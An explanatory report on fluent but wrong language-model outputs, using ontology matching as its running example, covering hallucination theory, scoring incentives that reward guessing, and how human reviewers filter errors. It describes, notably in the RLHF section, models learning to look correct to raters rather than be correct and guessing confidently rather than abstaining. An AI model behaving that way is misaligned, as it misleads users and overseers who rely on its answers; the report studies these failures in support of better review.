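# Plausible but incorrect outputs from language models, and how human review filters them

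## What a plausible but incorrect output is

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text whether or not the content is right. Some of their errors are obvious, but a plausible but incorrect output has the right form and fits what the reader already believes, so only a check against an outside source shows that it is wrong. Such outputs occur in medical notes, legal research, computer programs and database maintenance. A common safeguard is to have a person review the outputs before anyone relies on them, and how well this works depends on what the reviewer knows.

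Ontology matching is a small example of the problem. An ontology is a structured vocabulary of concepts from a field and the relations between them. Two groups that describe the same field rarely choose the same words, and ontology matching means finding which concepts in one vocabulary mean the same as concepts in the other. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), a research community founded in 2004, sets test problems for software that does this. OAEI's *Conference track* (2025) contains 16 vocabularies about organising conferences. One of them, Cmt, has 36 classes (kinds of thing) and is based on a real conference-management tool.

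Another vocabulary in the collection, Conference, has a class named Chair. The reference data (answers that experts prepared in advance) match it to Chairman in Cmt. In *OAEI-LLM-T*, Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran the task with ten language models, mostly from 2024. OpenAI's gpt-4o found Chairman, the smaller gpt-4o-mini found no match, and Meta's llama-3-8b proposed a different Cmt class, ConferenceChair. A reader who has never organised a conference sees nothing wrong with ConferenceChair, because both vocabularies are about conferences and "chair" seems to mean the chair of the conference.

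The proposal had already passed the system's own checks. *Agent-OM* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2023) describes the matching system used in the experiment. For each concept, the system searches the other vocabulary for candidates with similar names, meanings and relations to other concepts, and ranks them. It then asks the language model, yes or no, whether each candidate in turn is equivalent to the concept in the context of a research conference. The highest-ranked candidate that gets a yes goes forward. The system repeats the search from the other vocabulary's side and keeps only matches found in both directions. ConferenceChair passed all these steps, but the yes-or-no question was meant to catch errors made by the same model that answered it.

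It is harder to say whether the match is wrong. *OAEI-LLM* (Qiang, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same example, classed it as disputed, because nobody can guarantee that the reference data is correct and a model may find a more precise match than the experts did. If Chair also covers session chairs, ConferenceChair is too narrow. If it means only the person in charge of the whole conference, llama-3-8b's answer may be as good as the experts'. A reviewer can't tell from the labels alone and has to look at how each vocabulary uses the word.

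### Plausible, correct and true

An output is plausible to a reader if nothing the reader knows gives them a reason to reject it. It is correct, in the sense used for published scores, if it agrees with the reference data. It is true if it describes the world accurately, so a match is true if the two concepts mean the same thing. People easily confuse these properties, especially correctness and truth. The table assumes that the match between Chair and Chairman is true, and varies whether it is plausible and whether it is correct.

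| Proposed match | In the reference data? | True? | How it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and Chairman | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Chair and Chairman, if the experts had overlooked it | No | Yes | Incorrect |
| Chair and ConferenceFurniture | No | No | Incorrect |
| A pair that the experts and the model both misjudged | Yes | No | Correct |

The overlooked match is a real and recurring case. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Crowd-OM*, note that several annual OAEI reports found model-based systems proposing additional matches that the current reference data lack, and that miscounting such cases has skewed the scores. They call a match disputed when it appears only in the model's output or only in the reference data, and they send those matches to human reviewers. (The earlier papers use "disputed" more narrowly, for a proposal that is related to the expected answer but differs from it.)

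If the experts and the model make the same error, they don't disagree, so reviewing only disputed matches will not find it. It is unclear how often this happens in the conference data, but there is good reason to question the reference. It began as the majority opinion of three evaluators. In *Conference v2.0*, Cheatham and Hitzler (2014) showed 13 experts the 168 reference matches that at least one good matching system had disagreed with, and the majority accepted only 106.

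An output in any row of the table can seem plausible or implausible. For example, someone who reads "chair" as a piece of furniture will reject Chair and Chairman, even though it is both correct and true.

### Plausible to whom

In 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates: "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the exchange to show a model guessing. The exchange also shows how much plausibility depends on the reader, since each date would seem plausible to nearly everyone except Kalai and his family, who know when his birthday is.

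For the purpose of review, an expert is someone who knows enough to judge a particular output without help, and a non-expert is someone who doesn't. Credentials are only a rough guide. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and named the right university, with a year that was off by one. A professor of machine learning could easily accept that wrong answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions that a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases. The lawyers knew the law but believed the cases were real.

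Non-experts can also catch some incorrect outputs. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" None of them declined to answer or said that it did not know. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". All three are wrong. A reader who doesn't know the abbreviation can't tell that the first two are wrong, but can reject the third because its initials don't spell PGGB.

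Presentation is part of what persuades a reader who can't check an output. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone have this effect, but adds that it still needs empirical testing. A match between two labels has no tone, so it probably seems plausible mainly because the words are similar. That would explain why matching ConferenceChair with Chair looks right.

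A reviewer's background can also lead them to approve an incorrect output. "NCI" usually means the National Cancer Institute, but in Australian research it more likely means the National Computational Infrastructure, an example that Qiang and colleagues give in *Crowd-OM*. An American reviewer who approves a match to the cancer institute may be right about the usual meaning but wrong for the vocabulary being matched, so reviewers need the context as well as the labels.

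### How this differs from hallucination

Most of the research uses the word "hallucination", and one common meaning of it is close to this report's subject. Kalai and Vempala quote the Merriam-Webster dictionary's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm".

The word "hallucination" has had other meanings. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace it from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, to summarisation, where it covered anything the source document did not support, even if true. It later came to mean fluent statements that are false about the world. In their example, a model has a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When someone asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has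 no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might call it true.

Liu and colleagues propose to make the standard explicit. The evaluator chooses a reference (a document, a database, the state of a simulated world) and a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict. Each claim in the output is then judged true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is judged false. A fixed answer key is the special case in which checking a claim means looking it up in a list. This seems the right way to read scores in ontology matching. It also shows a weakness in ordinary scoring, which has no "unknown" category and so penalizes the model equally for a pair that the experts never considered and a pair that they considered and rejected.

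Even a well-specified definition of this kind does not account for the reader. Kalai and colleagues divide a fixed set of plausible texts into valid ones and errors, regardless of who finds them plausible. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. That is a hallucination by the paper's definition, but any reader who spells out the word can reject it. In ontology matching, the term can also cover omissions. In *OAEI-LLM-T*, Qiang and colleagues count gpt-4o-mini's failure to find any match for Chair as a hallucination, but a missing match gives a reviewer nothing to approve or reject. It shows up only when someone compares the output with the reference data.

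### Where plausible errors come from

A model's fluency comes from pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Grammar and spelling patterns recur constantly, so the model learns them well. But if a person's birthday appears in only one obituary, the model may learn that a date belongs at that point in the sentence without learning which date, and it then produces a date anyway. Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove that pretraining creates this pressure towards error even if the training text contains no errors.

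Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People rate a collection of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings. The developer then adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

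In this procedure, correctness affects the reward only through the raters' judgments. Raters often work alone and under time pressure, and they can miss subtle errors or favour an assertive or long-winded answer. Wen and colleagues describe a gap "between what is correct and what looks correct to humans", and a model can earn higher ratings either by being correct more often or by looking correct more often. Kalai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that RLHF has reduced some kinds of error, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But when raters can't detect an error, RLHF doesn't reward the model for avoiding it and may reward it for being convincing.

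### Counting the errors

Two measures describe how well a model's matches agree with the reference data. A is the set of matches the model proposes, R is the set in the reference, and A ∩ R is the set of matches in both. Bars around a set denote the number of matches in it.

precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|

Precision is the share of the model's matches that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the model found. Suppose the reference holds 10 matches and the model proposes 8, of which 6 are in the reference. Then precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two into the F1 score, which is 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall), or 0.67 in this example.

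In this example, six matches appear in only one of the two sets, two in the model's output and four in the reference. An error like ConferenceChair adds one to each group and so lowers both measures, because the output includes a match that the reference lacks and omits Chairman, which the reference has.

Suppose a specialist finds that one of the model's two extra matches is true and adds it to the reference. Precision rises to 7/8, or 88%, and recall to 7/11, or 64%, even though the model's output hasn't changed.

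Reviewers also make errors, which need their own measures. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer approves (Wen and colleagues call it the human false positive rate). The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer rejects. Neither rate is informative alone, since a reviewer who approves everything has a false rejection rate of zero.

If the reference of 10 is right, 6 of the original 8 proposals are correct and 2 are wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves one of the wrong proposals and rejects one of the correct ones. The false acceptance rate is then 1/2, or 50%, and the false rejection rate is 1/6, or about 17%. Six matches remain, five of them correct. Precision rises from 75% to 83%, but recall falls from 60% to 50% and the F1 score falls from 0.67 to 0.63.

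The review made the combined score slightly worse, but it may still have been worth doing. In *OAEI-LLM-T*, Qiang and colleagues suggest that models that withhold uncertain matches suit biomedical work, where a wrong match is harmful, and that models that include more of them suit general uses where people can easily correct the results afterwards. The same reasoning applies to how strict a reviewer should be.

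Filtering starts before there is any output to review, when a team predicts where the model is likely to guess. The team then compares the outputs with reference data to find disputed cases, chooses reviewers, and divides the cases among them. It can use the reviewers' error rates to estimate how many wrong outputs still get through. The reviewers' decisions also reveal mistakes in the reference data, which the team should correct before using the data to train a model.

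## Predicting where a language model will guess

A team can use its review time better if it knows in advance which outputs the model probably guessed. Kalai and colleagues offer the most developed theory of when models guess, published in *Nature* in 2026 after a first version in September 2025. It explains why pretraining leaves a model prone to errors about some kinds of fact and not others, and why models keep guessing after later training that should teach them to stop.

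### From writing text to recognising valid text

The theory relates writing valid statements to recognising them. Someone who can reliably write down a stranger's birthday can also tell the right date from a wrong one. So a model that can't tell valid statements from errors will write errors, and Kalai and colleagues calculate a minimum for how many.

They take a finite collection of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test of classifying texts as valid or not, in which half the items come from the same distribution as the training text and half are errors picked with equal probability. A language model can take this test without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|,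 where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

Theorem 1 links the model's result on this test to the errors it writes:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own texts that are errors.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misjudges ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. A person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so for birthdays this term is tiny.
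- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half the test, which gives each error a share of 1/(2|E|). If the model misjudges an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so writes it at least twice as often as it occurs in the test. The model misjudges a valid text if it gives that text a probability of 1/|E| or less, so such texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. But a calibrated model produces low-probability texts about as often as the training distribution does, and the rest of those texts must be errors.

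Suppose the only texts are the 365 possible statements of one person's birthday, and the model has learned nothing about this person. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, and so classifies every date as incorrect. This is a mistake only for the correct date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The minimum error rate is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

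A model can avoid the bound without learning the birthday only if δ is large. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it gives that answer far more probability than the training text does. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the texts above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, so pretraining tends to reduce δ.

### Facts that appear once in training

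For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data, according to Kalai and colleagues. One could in principle count this share. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so the minimum error rate for them is close to zero, and models do rarely get them wrong.

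The share of things seen only once is used to estimate how much remains unseen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably never appear at all, and the model can only guess those. This doesn't mean that the model gets the once-seen birthdays wrong.

The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

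where sr is the share of once-seen facts, N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, about half a percentage point. The third is about 12 points with a million examples and 1.5 points with a hundred million, so the simple "20% means 20%" needs a very large collection.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The error rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, halved the error rate in some cases but made the model less calibrated, which fits the role of δ in the theorem.

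No real model meets all the assumptions. Training text contains errors, and it does not consist of dialogues on the questions users later ask. The theorem on once-seen facts also treats each fact as random, independent of the others and written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these conditions fail. Calibration is an exception, because developers deliberately break it when they later train a model to decline to answer. Many products can also search the web. The theory is therefore a better guide to which kinds of item are risky than to how many errors a finished product will make.

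### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce errors, and they choose between versions by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. For example, a guess at a birthday with a one-in-365 chance of being right still scores higher on average than "I don't know".

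A penalty for errors can make abstaining the better choice. If a correct answer earns 1 point and errors carry no penalty, a model that is 60% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.6 from guessing and 0 from abstaining. If an error loses 3 points, the expected score from guessing falls to 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. In general, with a penalty of L points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

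| Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show the effect on real models. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on it. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was two points more accurate but made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error subtracted one, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

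Most of the tests that developers report create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's scoring guide gives 3 or 4 out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors.

Researchers in ontology matching often report F1, which penalises wrong matches, but only lightly. If h of the proposed matches A are in the reference R, F1 equals 2h / (|A| + |R|). Adding a proposal increases the denominator by 1 and, if the proposal is correct, the numerator by 2. This raises the expected score whenever the proposal's chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. In the earlier example, F1 was 0.67 before the review, so adding any match with a better than one-in-three chance of being correct would raise the expected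 score. A developer who tunes a matching system for F1 will end up with some proposals that are more likely wrong than right, and reviewers will have to find them.

### Right in form, wrong in content

Kalai and colleagues start from a set of texts that are already plausible, so their theorems don't explain why errors look right. Errors probably look right because pretraining teaches a model the usual form of an answer better than it teaches rare facts. A model that lacks a fact can still produce an answer in the usual form, and a non-expert can check the form but not the content. If so, most of the errors that remain after pretraining would be ones that a non-expert can't catch.

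This argument could be wrong, because a model that lacks the answer might produce a muddled explanation or wording that signals uncertainty.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, put 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems to 38 language models. Each problem had a plain version and one with an added passage that looked relevant but left the answer unchanged. Each model answered every version five times, with and without a request for an explanation, which gave 45,402 scored responses. Another language model graded them against worked solutions, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. When the models had to explain themselves, the results were:

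| Share of responses | Plain problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage cut accuracy by 13 points but barely changed the presentation. The last row combines right and wrong answers, but it still lets us calculate the minimum share of wrong answers that followed from their reasoning. With the passage, 50.9% of answers were wrong and only 15.4% failed to follow from the reasoning. Even if every answer in that 15.4% was wrong, about 70% of the wrong answers still followed from the stated reasoning, and a reader who checks only whether the explanation is coherent would accept them.

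However, these errors had a different cause from a wrong birthday. Each problem contained everything needed to solve it, and the extra passage caused the faulty reasoning. The experiment supports the claim that wrong answers tend to keep their form, but it doesn't show that missing facts are the reason.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying missing facts in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) 142 factual questions, 78 general and 64 from specialist or deliberately difficult sets. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. The models got 57.4% of the specialist or difficult questions wrong, against 34.0% of the general ones, and the gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model.

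Rarity is only one possible reason for that gap. More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to make models repeat common misconceptions, and 14 of the 142 questions referred to answer options that were missing from the prompt. Without those 14, the gap remains, with error rates of 54.5% and 28.6%, but the difference in question sources could still explain it.

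The study's evidence on wording is more useful to a reviewer. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge such as "I think" or "might". They hedged more often when wrong (24.7% of answers) than when right (11.1%). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Sadi and colleagues summarise this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. The AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

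They also asked every question in a version with its subject removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of these cases. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned that something was missing or named the person the model had assumed. Matching two labels without their context is a similar task, and a system that must answer yes or no, like the one that approved ConferenceChair, cannot ask for the missing context.

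Together, the two studies give the argument fair support. In both, most wrong answers looked much like right ones, although a hedge, when present, helps somewhat to tell them apart. Neither study tested how non-experts judged the answers.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing directly with its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test consists of factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and the model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

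Results for the leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis published the October 2026 figures below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Reported | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
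| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

A model with a guessing rate of 50% can still get most of its answers right. The test's overall score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which, together with its guessing rate, implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong. Excluding partial answers, about 21% of Claude's answers and about 7% of Carbon's were wrong. The questions are hard by design, so neither figure carries over to a particular matching task, but the threefold difference is a reason to find out how readily a model declines to answer before planning the review.

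Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) shows that a model that guesses less can score lower on accuracy. On an earlier version of the test, Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, but Argon's guessing rate was 15% and Astra's was 51%. When wrong answers count against a model, the two are almost level, with Argon at 42 and Astra at 43.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

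Google's results can be read as evidence against the theory, because Google released two models that seldom guess even though most tests are still scored mainly on accuracy. Supporters of the theory would probably reply that incentives have begun to change, since Artificial Analysis includes its test with penalties in the overall index it uses to rank models. The dates fit this explanation, but nobody outside Google knows why it trained the models as it did.

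A more serious difficulty is that a model can only choose to guess if it has some sense of being unsure. If it doesn't register a problem as difficult, it has no reason to abstain, however the test is scored. In the economics experiment, Akimitsu separately asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10. The ratings identified the hardest problems but otherwise barely predicted accuracy, which was 67% on the quarter of problems rated easiest and 68% on the next quarter. The irrelevant passage reduced accuracy most in the easiest-rated quarter, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 in the hardest-rated. The difference is partly because the models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated cases and so could not get worse on them.

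Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a poor fit between the model and the task, regardless of incentives. For instance, models process text in chunks called tokens, so they count letters badly even in common words. Kalai and colleagues also put invented citations in this category. Publications are mentioned in many places, so few should be facts that a model saw only once in training, but models have often made them up. These errors don't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but they make the theory a weaker guide for reviewers. Models are less likely to get a well-documented fact wrong than an obscure one, but reviewers can't assume it is correct.

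Their own experiment with stated error penalties supports the same conclusion. Four leading models of the time abstained more when told that errors would be penalized, but at the two highest penalties all of them still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. It is plausible that developers had trained these models under accuracy scoring and that different training would produce better judgment, but the experiment can't settle this.

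Sadi and colleagues interpret their models' tendency to answer incomplete questions as the pattern that accuracy scoring would produce. The same pattern would also appear if the models failed to detect that the subject was missing, and the researchers say they did not test mechanisms. The incentive explanation is convincing when a model lacks a fact and could detect the gap. It explains much less about reasoning errors, so a model trained to abstain more will still make some confident mistakes.

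### Signs that an item needs checking

Several features of an item are visible before anyone knows whether the output is right:

- The answer is an arbitrary detail, such as a date, a code, a citation or the expansion of an abbreviation. Nothing about the rest of the sentence would reveal a wrong one.
- Few sources contain the fact. In matching, this can be true of very ordinary words. "Chair" is everywhere, but what one vocabulary means by Chair may be recorded only in that vocabulary's own file.
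- The question leaves something out. A bare "NCI" has more than one reasonable reading, and the model will probably choose one without mentioning the others.
- The prompt contains related material that doesn't bear on the answer, such as a long definition of a neighbouring concept.
- The system had no option to decline, or had one and hardly ever used it.

Asking a model the same question again can reveal that it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so even someone who didn't know the right one could tell that it was guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that withholding an answer when two attempts disagreed reduced errors but also withheld some correct answers. Agreement between attempts is less informative. In Akimitsu's experiment, the models gave much the same answer across five attempts with or without the misleading passage, and those without a separate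 reasoning mode repeated their wrong answers more consistently when the passage was present. The settings favoured repetition by making the models pick the most likely next word each time, but a misled model can be perfectly consistent under any settings.

A reviewer should treat a hedge as a reason to check an item, but should not skip an item because the model sounds confident, gives a complete explanation or rates it as easy.

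## Comparing outputs with reference data and sorting the mismatches

The warning signs help a team decide where to look before it knows which outputs are right. A team that has reference data can also compare every output with it. In ontology matching, the comparison goes as follows:

1. Run the matching system on the two vocabularies and collect its matches. In the simplest setting, which Qiang and colleagues chose in 2024, each concept may appear in at most one match.
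2. Set aside the matches that are also in the reference.
3. Put the rest in two lists: matches that only the system proposed, and matches that only the reference contains.
4. Look for entries in the two lists that share a concept. Chair–ConferenceChair and Chair–Chairman are rival answers to the same question, so a reviewer should see them together.

In the earlier example, the first list has 2 matches and the second has 4. If one of the 2 shares a concept with one of the 4, reviewers have five cases: one pair of competing matches, one model proposal with no counterpart in the reference, and three reference matches for which the model proposed nothing.

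A short program can do all four steps. Classifying each mismatch takes more judgment, and the choice of reviewer depends on the classification.

### Six types of mismatch

Qiang and colleagues proposed a classification in 2024 along with a dataset, OAEI-LLM. Their 2025 version, OAEI-LLM-T, applies the classification to seven OAEI tracks (sets of test problems): human and mouse anatomy, conferences, food composition, biodiversity, materials science, general knowledge graphs and the digital humanities. The tracks have 49 reference alignments in total, each covering one pair of vocabularies, and 24 of these are about conferences.

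The ten models came from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. All are now several generations old, and the freely downloadable ones were small even for their time, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The classification of mismatches is still useful, though the models' scores are out of date.

It has two main categories. A match is "missing" if only one side has an answer for the concepts involved, and "incorrect" if both sides have an answer and the answers differ. These are the examples that Qiang and colleagues give:

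| Category | Sub-category | Reference | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Missing from the model | Chairman = Chair | No match |
| Missing | Missing from the reference | No match | Chairman = Chair |
| Incorrect | Too broad | Chairman = Chair | ConferenceRole = Chair |
| Incorrect | Too narrow | Chairman = Chair | SessionChair = Chair |
| Incorrect | False | Chairman = Chair | ConferenceFurniture = Chair |
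| Incorrect | Related ("disputed" in the papers' narrower sense) | Chairman = Chair | ConferenceChair = Chair |

The boundaries between the incorrect types are blurred. A conference chair is presumably a kind of chair, so ConferenceChair could go under "too narrow" as easily as SessionChair does. A program can settle some of these cases, because the model's answer and the expected answer always come from the same vocabulary, and the vocabulary's file normally lists which classes are subclasses of which. People then need to judge only the pairs that the file doesn't cover.

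### Near misses

Qiang and colleagues break down the results for the anatomy track, where the task is to match a vocabulary of mouse anatomy with one of human anatomy. Very few of the incorrect matches were "false", meaning irrelevant to the expected answer. Most were related or too narrow, and a few were too broad.

The matching system's design probably explains part of this. Its search step passed on at most the three most similar candidates for each concept, and only those with a similarity score of at least 0.90, so irrelevant concepts rarely reached the model.

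A different method gave a similar result. *The Science Data Lake* (2026) describes a database of 293 million papers, for which a program produced 16,150 matches involving 13 ontologies by measuring how similar the texts were. A check of 300 of them found:

| Similarity score | Matches checked | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 50 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 100 | 51 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 100 | 13 |
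| 0.65 to 0.75 | 50 | 0 |

All 49 wrong matches in the 0.85 to 0.95 band were near misses, meaning the two concepts were meaningfully related but not equivalent. A reviewer who approved every match between related concepts in that band would have approved all 49.

Near misses are the hardest errors for a non-expert to catch. A non-expert can usually tell whether two concepts belong to the same subject, but that doesn't separate a near miss from a correct match, because both pair concepts from the same subject. Anyone who speaks English can reject ConferenceFurniture as a match for Chair, but rejecting SessionChair requires knowing that Chair in this vocabulary also covers people who chair other things.

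*Ontology Matching with Large Language Models and Prioritized Depth-First Search* (Taboada, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Its system, MILA, searched a vocabulary of diseases for the counterpart of "clear cell sarcoma of soft tissue". The top candidate was "kidney clear cell sarcoma", with a similarity of 0.956 out of 1. It scored so high because the soft tissue disease is also listed as "clear cell sarcoma - not kidney", which shares most of its words with the name of the kidney disease. The right answer, "clear cell sarcoma", came second. A reader without medical training who saw only the two main names would have little reason to object, but could have spotted the error from the alternative name.

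How much a near miss matters depends on the use. A search for chairs that also returns session chairs does little harm, but a program that uses the same match to move records from one database to another will label every chair a session chair.

### Matches that the reference lacks

When the reference data contains no competing match for a proposed one, the proposal may be an error or a true match that the experts overlooked. The proportions of errors and overlooked matches vary widely in recent Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) work.

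*Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign with 20 participating systems. One track covered the circular economy, the reuse and recycling of materials. In the final scoring, four systems had between 81 and 88 matches each, and at least half of each system's matches were not in the reference. The organisers counted these as errors and looked for causes. All four systems had matched concepts whose names merely shared a word, and two, including the model-based Agent-OM, had made errors involving synonyms. Matcha, another of the systems, at first had 222 wrong matches. When the organisers kept only its matches with a confidence score of at least 0.9, the wrong ones fell to 46 and no correct ones were lost. However, all the matches to which Matcha gave its highest score were wrong.

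Results from a new defence and security track show the opposite for some vocabularies. In *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues (2026) ran several matching systems, most of them not built on large language models, on eight pairs of vocabularies and checked by hand the matches that only one system had found. Between a NATO data model and a vocabulary for mobile devices, 97% of the 199 matches found only by LogMap, a long-established system, were correct. Between the same NATO model and a vocabulary about buildings, LogMap alone found 38 matches, and 5% were correct.

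Agreement between systems was a better, though imperfect, sign that a match was correct. When at least two unrelated systems proposed the same match, it was correct between 67% and 94% of the time, depending on the vocabularies.

Dilworth and colleagues did most of the checking themselves and plan a wider review by experts in the field. They chose not to publish precision and recall against the resulting reference because it contains only matches that at least one of the systems found, so it would favour similar systems.

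The figure ranged from 5% to 97% for one system, so a team can't apply a general rule to matches missing from the reference. It has to check a sample of its own system's matches for its own pair of vocabularies.

### Cautious and aggressive matchers

A cautious model leaves out uncertain matches, while an aggressive one proposes them. In the anatomy results of Qiang and colleagues, the GPT, Claude and Qwen models were cautious: they left out more matches that were in the reference than they proposed matches that were not. The Gemma and GLM models were aggressive. Among the Llama models, llama-3-8b was cautious but llama-3.1-8b was aggressive, so a team that upgrades its model should repeat this comparison.

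The balance between missed and extra matches also varies with the vocabularies being compared. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) notes that Agent-OM, the system behind these results, first entered OAEI's campaign in 2025. The scores that Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues published imply that on anatomy it missed about 177 reference matches and proposed about 57 that the reference lacked. On the circular economy, it missed about 7 and proposed about 43 extra. Agent-OM thus seems to propose too few matches on anatomy and too many on the circular economy. Part of the difference may come from the references, because an incomplete reference makes any matcher appear to propose too many.

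A reviewer can deal with a wrong proposal by looking at it once, but finding an omitted match by hand can mean searching the entire other vocabulary, which for human anatomy has 3,304 classes. This favours models that propose matches aggressively, provided that reviewers reject the wrong ones.

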